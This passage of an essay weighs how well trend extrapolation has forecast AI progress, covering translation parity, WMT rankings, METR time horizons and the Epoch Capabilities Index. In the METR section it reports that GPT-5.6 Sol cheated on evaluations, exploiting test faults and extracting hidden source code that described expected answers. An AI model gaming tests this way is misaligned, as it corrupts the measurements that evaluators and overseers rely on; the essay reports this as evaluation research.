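Its error counts also make machine translation look worse than its editing times do. In 2022 machine translations had about 50 errors per thousand words, compared with about 10 after one professional had reviewed them and 5 after a second review. They had five times as many errors as text reviewed once, although the time needed to edit them was within a factor of two of the target.

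### Does the curve have to flatten?

*The path to signularity is not linear*, by Logrus Global, another translation company, argues that the forecast is "definitely incorrect" because halving an AI system's error rate gets exponentially more expensive. It replaces the straight line with a hand-drawn curve that levels off, and suggests that machines may never match human translators.

Logrus Global's evidence that progress isn't linear is thin. It fine-tuned two translation models, one with 7.6 million parameters and one with 4.7 billion, and measured them with hLEPOR, an automatic score. The larger model scored 0.60 and the smaller one 0.49. That is a small gain for about 600 times as many parameters, but two models are too few to tell whether gains are shrinking. The result fits a constant gain of about 0.012 per doubling of parameters equally well, and Translated's explanation already assumes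 that equal gains require exponentially more resources. Logrus Global is certain that the right curve for the time-to-edit data isn't straight, yet it concedes that many different curves would fit.

Logrus Global's premise about halving errors supports a better argument. Suppose that each halving takes ten times the resources, and that resources grow tenfold every five years. Errors then halve every five years, and if the time to edit in excess of 1 second is proportional to errors, that excess shrinks as shown in the table. The disagreement is therefore over whether doubling resources removes a fixed number of seconds or a fixed share of what remains. Scaling laws for the loss of translation networks have the second form, which supports Logrus Global's position. But time to edit is a different measure from loss, and a curve of this kind can look straight for years.

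### What does "matching" mean?

Translated's target is one definition of matching a human translator. Researchers more often claim human parity, meaning that evaluators find no difference in quality between machine translations and professional human ones. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed parity for Chinese-to-English news translation because evaluators' scores for the machine and human translations showed no statistically significant difference.

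A small test makes that criterion easier to meet. Suppose human translations are truly 2 points better on a 100-point scale, and scores for individual sentences typically vary by 15 points. With 100 sentences from each side, chance moves the difference between the averages by about 2 points, so the test will often miss the gap. With 10,000 sentences from each side, chance moves it by only about 0.2 points, and the gap is obvious.

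Two replies the same year found other problems. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations. The translators had no clear preference when judging the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred the human version when reading whole documents. A sentence can be fine on its own and still call an organisation by a different name than the sentence before. Toral and colleagues pointed out that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. The human translators did better than the machine on sentences originally written in Chinese.

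The annual WMT contest has since dealt with both problems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that use whole documents, all originally written in the language the systems translate from.

### People against machines at WMT

In some of its evaluations, WMT has experts mark every error in a translation and grade how serious it is. The organisers rank the human reference translation alongside the systems. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected these ranks for 2022 to 2024. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in the first two years, but in none of the three pairs in 2024.

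The language pairs changed from year to year, so part of this shift could come from the choice of languages. English to German was the only pair included in all three years. For that pair, one human reference came first and another came third out of 16 systems in 2022. In 2023, the only human reference came first. In 2024, the two human references came sixth and ninth out of 19.

Poor references are only part of the explanation. The experts found at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference passages, depending on the language pair. The cleanest reference, English to Spanish in 2024, had errors in 19% of passages and still finished eighth out of 15. A machine's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without a professional translator's rate for comparison. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) reports that 56% of its previous model's outputs on real-world texts contained an accuracy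 problem, but gives no human figure for the same texts.

Kocmi and colleagues report that in 2025 the human reference was in the winning group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than all other models in 14 of them. The organisers had picked harder texts than usual, using a program that estimates how difficult a text is for modern translation systems, so the selection favoured the human translators if it favoured anyone.

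In the 2026 results, by contrast, translations that people wrote from scratch had the highest average score. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the scores for 16 language pairs from the contest's released data, but only six of those pairs include human translations. The analysis is also not the official ranking, and it comes from a team that entered one of the 44 systems, which chose among several models' outputs.

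Human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, ranks eighth if every scored passage counts equally and second if every document does. Counting by document gives much more weight to speech, because a transcript of speech contributes only one passage, while a software document can contribute up to 37.

Speech is also where the machines did worst. The automatic transcripts contained errors, and evaluators compared the translations with the original videos. Human translations from scratch scored about the same on speech as on other material (83.4 and 83.8 out of 100). The entry by Kanojia and colleagues scored 69.2 on speech and 80.2 on other material. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows a similar weakness, scoring 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with a video or screenshot.

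The human lead over the best machines was probably small. The researchers' entry trailed human translations from scratch by 5.7 points and the average of six leading machine systems by 5.9, although the two comparisons cover different sets of languages. Much of the human advantage in 2026 therefore seems to lie in understanding speech and images, which matters for translating video but wasn't the subject of most translation forecasts.

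Individual evaluators are also unreliable. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that agreement between them varies substantially with the marking scheme, the languages and the type of text. When Tencent asked ten professional annotators to score the same translations out of 100, their scores for a single translation typically varied by about 16 points. Averaging over a thousand passages removes most of this noise, but not a bias that all the evaluators share, such as a preference for fluent text.

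Fewer future results will compare a machine with a person working alone. In its plans for the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged the translators who produce reference translations to start from machine output, and said that many language pairs would have no human reference.

### Sentences chosen because machines fail

Zouhar, Bafna and about 260 contributors (2026) instead looked for whatever machines still get wrong. Their Last Translation Benchmark has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine, but these nurses must be men, so the sentence poses the same kind of problem as Bar-Hillel's box in the pen. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word.

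Each contributor wrote a text, a correct translation and one or more rules, such as "the word for nurse must not imply a woman". A language model then checked translations against the rules. The platform accepted an example only if the human translation passed and at least eight of ten machine translations failed.

The researchers selected 911 examples for scoring, mostly for their difficulty. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on between 37% and 44% of them, depending on which model did the checking. The human translations passed on at least 90%.

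We can infer almost nothing from these percentages about how often machines fail in ordinary use. Even if a system mistranslates only one sentence in a thousand, someone could collect enough of those sentences to build a benchmark on which it scores zero. Contributors needed about ten attempts, on average, to find one valid example, even though they were trying to make the machines fail. But the platform's choice of systems for filtering examples doesn't fully explain the low scores, because 19 of the 29 systems tested were not used as filters and also did badly.

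The human score is just as hard to interpret, because the person who wrote the translation also wrote the rules for judging it. Zouhar and colleagues therefore asked 22 other people to rate translations of 317 examples, first without seeing the rules and then with them:

| Translation | Rating without rules | Rating with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |

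Human translators were ahead both times, but the gap grew from 4 points to 23 once the raters knew what to look for. In cases like the nurses example, the raters had probably overlooked a real mistake. In others, the contributor may have cared about something that most readers would not mind. Six language models that judged the translations without rules did worse than the human raters. All six preferred Gemini's translations to the human ones, even though people had collected the examples because machines fail on them.

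When the researchers showed the rules to the translating models in advance, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Some rules almost state the answer, but the size of the change suggests that models often fail because they don't notice a difficulty they could handle. Rules that the models wrote for themselves raised the pass rate only to 13%.

A trend drawn through future scores could mislead forecasters, because the organisers plan to keep adding examples and to update the models that must fail on them. Each new version should therefore be hard for the best systems of its time, and scores on successive versions could stay low for years while translation improves steadily. Measuring that improvement would require repeated tests on the same version.

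### What experts expected

In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers about when AI would reach various milestones. One milestone was translating about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but has no skill as a translator, for most types of text and most popular languages. The typical respondent gave this a 50% chance by about 2024.

The survey did not specify a test to settle the question, but evidence from WMT suggests that its date was about right for written text in widely used languages. In 2024 the best machine translations outranked professional reference translations, a higher standard than the work of an unskilled bilingual, in all three language pairs that experts marked in detail. A stricter judge could cite speech or the nurses as evidence that machines had still not reached the milestone in 2026.

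Progress is harder to forecast for less common languages because it depends on what developers choose to work on. Trombetti told TNW that perfect translation might never come for some rare languages and subjects. Tencent's previous translation model officially covered 38 languages and scored 64 out of 100 when translating between Chinese and 64 less common languages outside that set. After the company expanded its coverage to 102 languages, the next model scored 92. Tencent produced these scores with its own automatic judge, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Still, a forecaster extrapolating from the earlier scores could not have known that Tencent was about to add those languages.

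## How accurate have forecasts from AI trends been?

The 2016 survey's date for translation was about right, but nobody had agreed on a test that would settle the question. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. He published the first comparison in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

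| Benchmark | Typical forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school students) | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in video clips | 73% | 75% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the network | 70% | 67% |

The best score on MATH was 7% when the forecasters started. They expected it to reach about 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly optimistic. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, reached that score in 2022, three years early.

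Part of that gain came from how Google ran the test. Minerva solved 34% of the problems when it gave one answer to each, and 50% when its developers generated many solutions and took the most common answer. Even 34% was far above the forecast. On the altered images, however, progress was slower than the forecasters expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a larger tournament in 2022 with experts on the subject and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other kinds of questions. On four questions about AI that have since been settled, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One question was whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal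 standard in July 2025.

All four questions depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so the mistakes are weaker evidence of bias than four unrelated ones would be. But the bias seems to have lasted, because in 2026 FRI judged from recent benchmark results that the typical expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

### Scores near zero

Forecasting scores on a test is especially hard while every model still fails it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 3 September.

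A straight line on ordinary axes through the first two scores gives 40% for September. Extrapolating the ratio of solved to unsolved, the scale that straightened haemoglobin's curve, gives a better forecast. The ratio rose from about 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July, roughly tripling each month. At that rate it would have reached 1.95 on 3 September, which is a score of 66%.

That is impressively close, but the forecast uses only three scores from two companies' models, and a scale chosen in hindsight. Nobody could have made it in March, because the best scores then, 0.37% and 0.50%, came from models released at nearly the same time and so didn't show how fast the ratio would grow.

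GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 that same day with a different harness, the software that passes a game to the model and carries out its moves. The 63% score came from a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike, while the 99.9% score came from one that used features OpenAI had designed to help its models manage long histories. The choice of harness changed the score by 37 points, so a forecaster would have needed to specify the harness in advance.

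Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI, rose similarly. The best model solved about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 98% in September 2026. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and in June 2026 replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer as marked, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so the errors explain little of the low score in 2025.

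Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this is a problem for forecasters because scores on replacement tests aren't comparable with those on the old ones, and a trend on one test is a poor guide to another. Someone following speech recognition in 2013 might have predicted its 2015 scores, but could not have known that reading comprehension would start to improve rapidly after 2016.

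New tests, like the Last Translation Benchmark, tend to be designed so that models score low at first. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of valuable professional work on which the best model scored 12%. Given what happened with ARC-AGI-3, it would be unwise to infer much about 2027 from that score.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, puts easy and hard tasks on a common scale by measuring how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

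1. Skilled programmers and other specialists attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

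The curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is Hill's equation turned around, with h in the place of P50. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds on 67% of half-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes.

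A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people. It's also an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security.

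Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. They noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but they had only six models from that period.

### A back-test over one year

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has one of 3.5 minutes. From these figures and the doubling times, a forecaster could have made several predictions for February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6:

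| Method | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|
| Straight line on ordinary axes through both models | 87 minutes |
| 60 minutes, doubling every 207 days | about 190 minutes |
| Straight line on a logarithmic axis through both models | about 4 hours |
| 60 minutes, doubling every three to five months | 5 to 14 hours |
| METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

The forecast from a straight line on ordinary axes was too low by a factor of eight, and the forecast from the long-run doubling time was too low by a factor of nearly four. Only the tentative estimate from 2024 covered the result. The data did contain the right answer, but a cautious forecaster had good reason to prefer the longer trend, so the case is mixed evidence on the reliability of trend extrapolation.

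The comparison is inexact because it starts and ends with single models, each of which may lie above or below the general trend. The intervals are also wide, at 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If the true starting point was 106 minutes, doubling every 207 days would have given 5.6 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. But METR tested both models on many of the same tasks, so the errors in their estimated horizons are probably correlated, and METR is unlikely to have greatly underestimated the first horizon while greatly overestimating the second.

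The test also changed in January 2026, when *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. On the earlier set, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 minutes, so someone making these forecasts at the time would have predicted slightly shorter horizons. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made the fitted curves too flat and so raised the newest models' horizons. The correction lowered recent figures by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, while those for the two older models come from the January table.

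The new tasks changed the trend as well as the individual horizons. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. The starting date matters even more. On the new tasks METR gives three doubling times, which would produce very different forecasts:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
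| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row still relies on the old tasks for the oldest models. A short period shows a recent change more clearly but contains fewer models, so one unusual result has more influence.

### How much depends on the curve?

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways. The model had come so close to the end of the test that few tasks were hard enough to show where its success rate fell below 50%. The position of that point therefore depended heavily on the shape of the curve:

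| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Pretending it had solved every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Giving every model's curve the same steepness | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, correcting for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

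The second row is strange because a better record on short tasks gives the model a shorter 50% horizon. METR's curve implies almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve can fall more steeply, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

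The curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on task groups left out of the fit, so its estimate of about 8 hours deserves at least as much weight as the published one. Reasonable curves gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2.

Errors in task lengths tend to inflate the time horizons estimated for the newest models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many whose lengths METR has overestimated. To correct for this, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The result was too uncertain to rule out either no reduction in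 the horizon or a 60% reduction.

The drop on private tasks shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's result. Most models did about equally well with and without the public tasks, but Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on five public machine learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

Even the lowest figure in the table is well above the 190 minutes that the 207-day trend predicted. It is therefore fairly certain that the prediction was too low, but it could have been low by a factor of anywhere from less than two to nearly four.

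### Beyond the longest tasks

Measurement has become harder since then. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. None takes longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five.

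METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider its time horizon estimates reliable because the model cheated. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such attempts.

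METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR published its next general update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. They also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these useful.

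The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

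This makes sense on a logarithmic axis. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, a rise from 1 hour to 12 becomes a rise from 30 minutes to 6 hours, which is still twelvefold. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR assigning its strongest specialists to the hardest tasks, which the available data could not rule out. This check also doesn't cover the choice of tasks, which had already shortened the doubling time considerably in January.

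### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has another way around saturation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores reveal how much harder the new test is, which links the two into one scale. Epoch sets that scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

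In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose by roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and roughly 15 points a year after, an increase of about 90%. Extending the faster line from GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives 166 for early September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that Astra, released that month, scored 166. The slower rate would have given about 158.

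A straight line on ordinary axes worked very well for the index over a period in which the same kind of line failed badly for time horizons. These results are consistent because the index is close to a logarithmic scale of time horizons, so steady gains on it correspond to exponential growth in the length of tasks. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has gone with a gain of about five points on the index. At 15 points a year, that means a doubling every four months.

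The rate has changed little since then. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, but it covers different models and a shorter period, so the difference isn't good evidence of a second acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that results from public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

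A single index also hides differences between subjects. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who forecast programming ability from the overall index would have overestimated Astra and underestimated Fable, whose overall score was 164.

### Is a steeper slope emergence?

The acceleration of 2024 is the kind of break that Steinhardt warned forecasters about, but a steeper slope over time doesn't have to come from emergence. Suppose the index rises by 8 points each time developers double their resources. If resources double once a year, the index rises by 8 points a year. If investors then fund two doublings a year, it rises by 16 points a year, although each doubling still has the same effect.

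Plotting scores against resources instead of dates would distinguish these cases. If the line stays straight, developers are just increasing resources faster. If newer models do better than older ones with the same resources, the method has improved. Neither result would show an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning, a new training method, probably explains part of the acceleration. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) credits it with large gains in 2025, mostly without larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% between January and October. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model in September 2024, about five months after Epoch's date for the acceleration. That date is an estimate from noisy scores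 and could easily be wrong by five months, so the timing is consistent with the new method having contributed but doesn't prove it.

Some forecasters expected the effect of reasoning training to fade. While this training uses 1% of a developer's computing power, the developer can increase it tenfold and still use only 10% on it. Once it uses half, it can't grow much faster than total computing power. This is a good reason to expect the faster trend to end at some point, but the index had not shown a slowdown by September 2026.

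Emergence may still have played a part, because language models may have had to succeed often enough to earn rewards before reinforcement learning was worthwhile. The break would then have come from smooth progress in pretraining combined with a new method that could use it. The evidence on spending, like the evidence on method, suggests ordinary causes. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of a later acceleration at Anthropic, though how much AI itself contributed to that acceleration is disputed.

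### Forecasts that relied on these trends

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She chose a higher figure to allow for a possible acceleration.

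Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three weeks later. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, though she didn't take the exact figure literally. Todd was more cautious in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* At 50% success, Opus 4.6 was slightly above the recent trend but well within the margin of error, and at 80% it was on the trend or slightly below it. Naam reports that Todd later used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, the outcome may still fall inside Cotra's original range.

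The best-known forecast to err in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. It describes AI systems that automate AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. The team later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

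One of the misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, compared the scenario with results in August 2025. The best score had been about 64% when the scenario appeared, and the forecast was 85% by the end of that August. The actual score was about 75%, so models had made roughly half of the expected gain.

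Another commenter noted that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes, while the scenario's fastest curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. He called this strong evidence against the curve because he could not see how the horizon would grow nearly tenfold within a few months. No model reached four hours by December, but METR measured about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview the following spring. The forecast was wrong by a few months, much less than it had seemed in August. Forecasts of exponential growth are easy to misjudge partway through, because even a tenfold shortfall is only about three doublings.

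### What about real work?

Time horizons could match a forecast exactly and still be a misleading measure of how much useful work AI can do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are artificial, because a program must be able to score them, mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, and no other people or AI agents are involved. He also considers the sample of people timed on the tasks too small and unrepresentative. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and that an employee who already knows a project would finish many of them faster than the people it timed.

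Naam compares the forecasts with records of how staff at AI companies use their models. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from the capability index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and the forecast in *AI 2027* was too high by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

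OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, by contrast, reports that the estimated success rate of the company's coding agents rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

METR's curve can reconcile these findings. Fitting it to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, and treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives the following rough horizons:

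| Month in 2026 | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. The 80% horizon barely grows, because the success rate rose more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. The 80% figures are distant extrapolations from only two data points for each month, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the models improved. Still, the results illustrate how a forecast that is nearly right about the tasks AI systems sometimes complete can be far too optimistic about the tasks they complete reliably.

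## Does emergence imply faster or slower progress than the trend?

Some published forecasts have overestimated AI progress and others have underestimated it. People who call intelligence a complex, emergent phenomenon also disagree about whether progress will be slower or faster than the trend. Some expect it to be slower because they think people can't engineer what they don't understand. Others expect decisive abilities to arrive earlier than the trend suggests.

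### The complexity brake

In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that exponential advances in technology would lead, around 2045, to a "singularity" at which machines far exceed the intelligence of all people combined. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disagreed in a 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near* (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2015). They argued that the singularity would need much better software as well as faster hardware, and that this software would require a deep scientific understanding of either the brain or intelligence in general.

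Allen and Greaves expected understanding of the brain to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more often they have to revise their theories. Allen and Greaves thought the brake would ease one day, since the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys physical laws. But they expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

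Kurzweil replied the same year that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain itself. He calculated that the compressed human genome holds about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain, so most of the brain's detail must come from repeated patterns and learning. His count leaves out whatever the cell and the developing body contribute, but it suggests that a fairly short set of instructions can produce an intelligent system. Someone could still have those instructions without understanding the result. For example, the rules of the Game of Life fit in two sentences, but reading them isn't enough to know what the R pentomino will do.

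AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to produce the software Allen discusses: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Developers built language models the third way, which required much less theory than he and Greaves expected. The two had criticised AI researchers for building narrow expert systems and then trying to combine them, whereas children learn about the world in general first and specialise later. Developers now train models in roughly the order children learn, first on general text and then on particular tasks, without a theory of cognition.

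The complexity brake better describes attempts to explain trained networks than attempts to build them. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain how one small network adds two numbers, while developers were building models thousands of times larger. Allen and Greaves may still be right that there will be no singularity by 2045, but slow progress in brain science is no longer a good reason to think so.

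### Can people build a mind they cannot model?

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine at least as intelligent as people, is impossible for mathematical reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) condenses the argument into four steps:

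1. To build AGI, engineers must reproduce in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex, dynamic system.
3. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets a computer reproduce it.
4. So AGI is impossible, at least on computers.

Simon (2023) calls Landgrebe and Smith's claim about modelling the linchpin of their book. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon 2024) reconstructs their argument, in which an imperfect model is good enough if people can rely on its predictions in the context where they need them. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can have such a model of the relevant systems.

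Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the claim on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over one long history equals its average across many copies at one moment. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The two factors average 1.05, so average wealth across many gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a good round and a bad round together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

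Both results come from a one-line calculation, so a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they believe lack recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends on that lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish.

A natural reply is that engineers can build an intelligent system without a model of intelligence, as long as they have a measure of success and a procedure that keeps adjusting the system to improve it. Evolution produced brains this way, and developers train networks without knowing in advance what the weights should be. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer points out that people often build things they don't understand, and suggests that the complexity argument may really show that nobody can give formal guarantees of an AI system's safety.

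Landgrebe and Smith answer that a trained network is itself a mathematical model and fails for the same reason. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that a fixed function exists when the world keeps changing. The usual statistical guarantees also require new data to come from the same distribution as the training data.

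All of this is correct, but models can work without such a guarantee. AI weather models have none, and they forecast well. They have difficulty with unprecedented extremes, as one would expect from Landgrebe and Smith's argument, but this limits their forecasts without making forecasting impossible.

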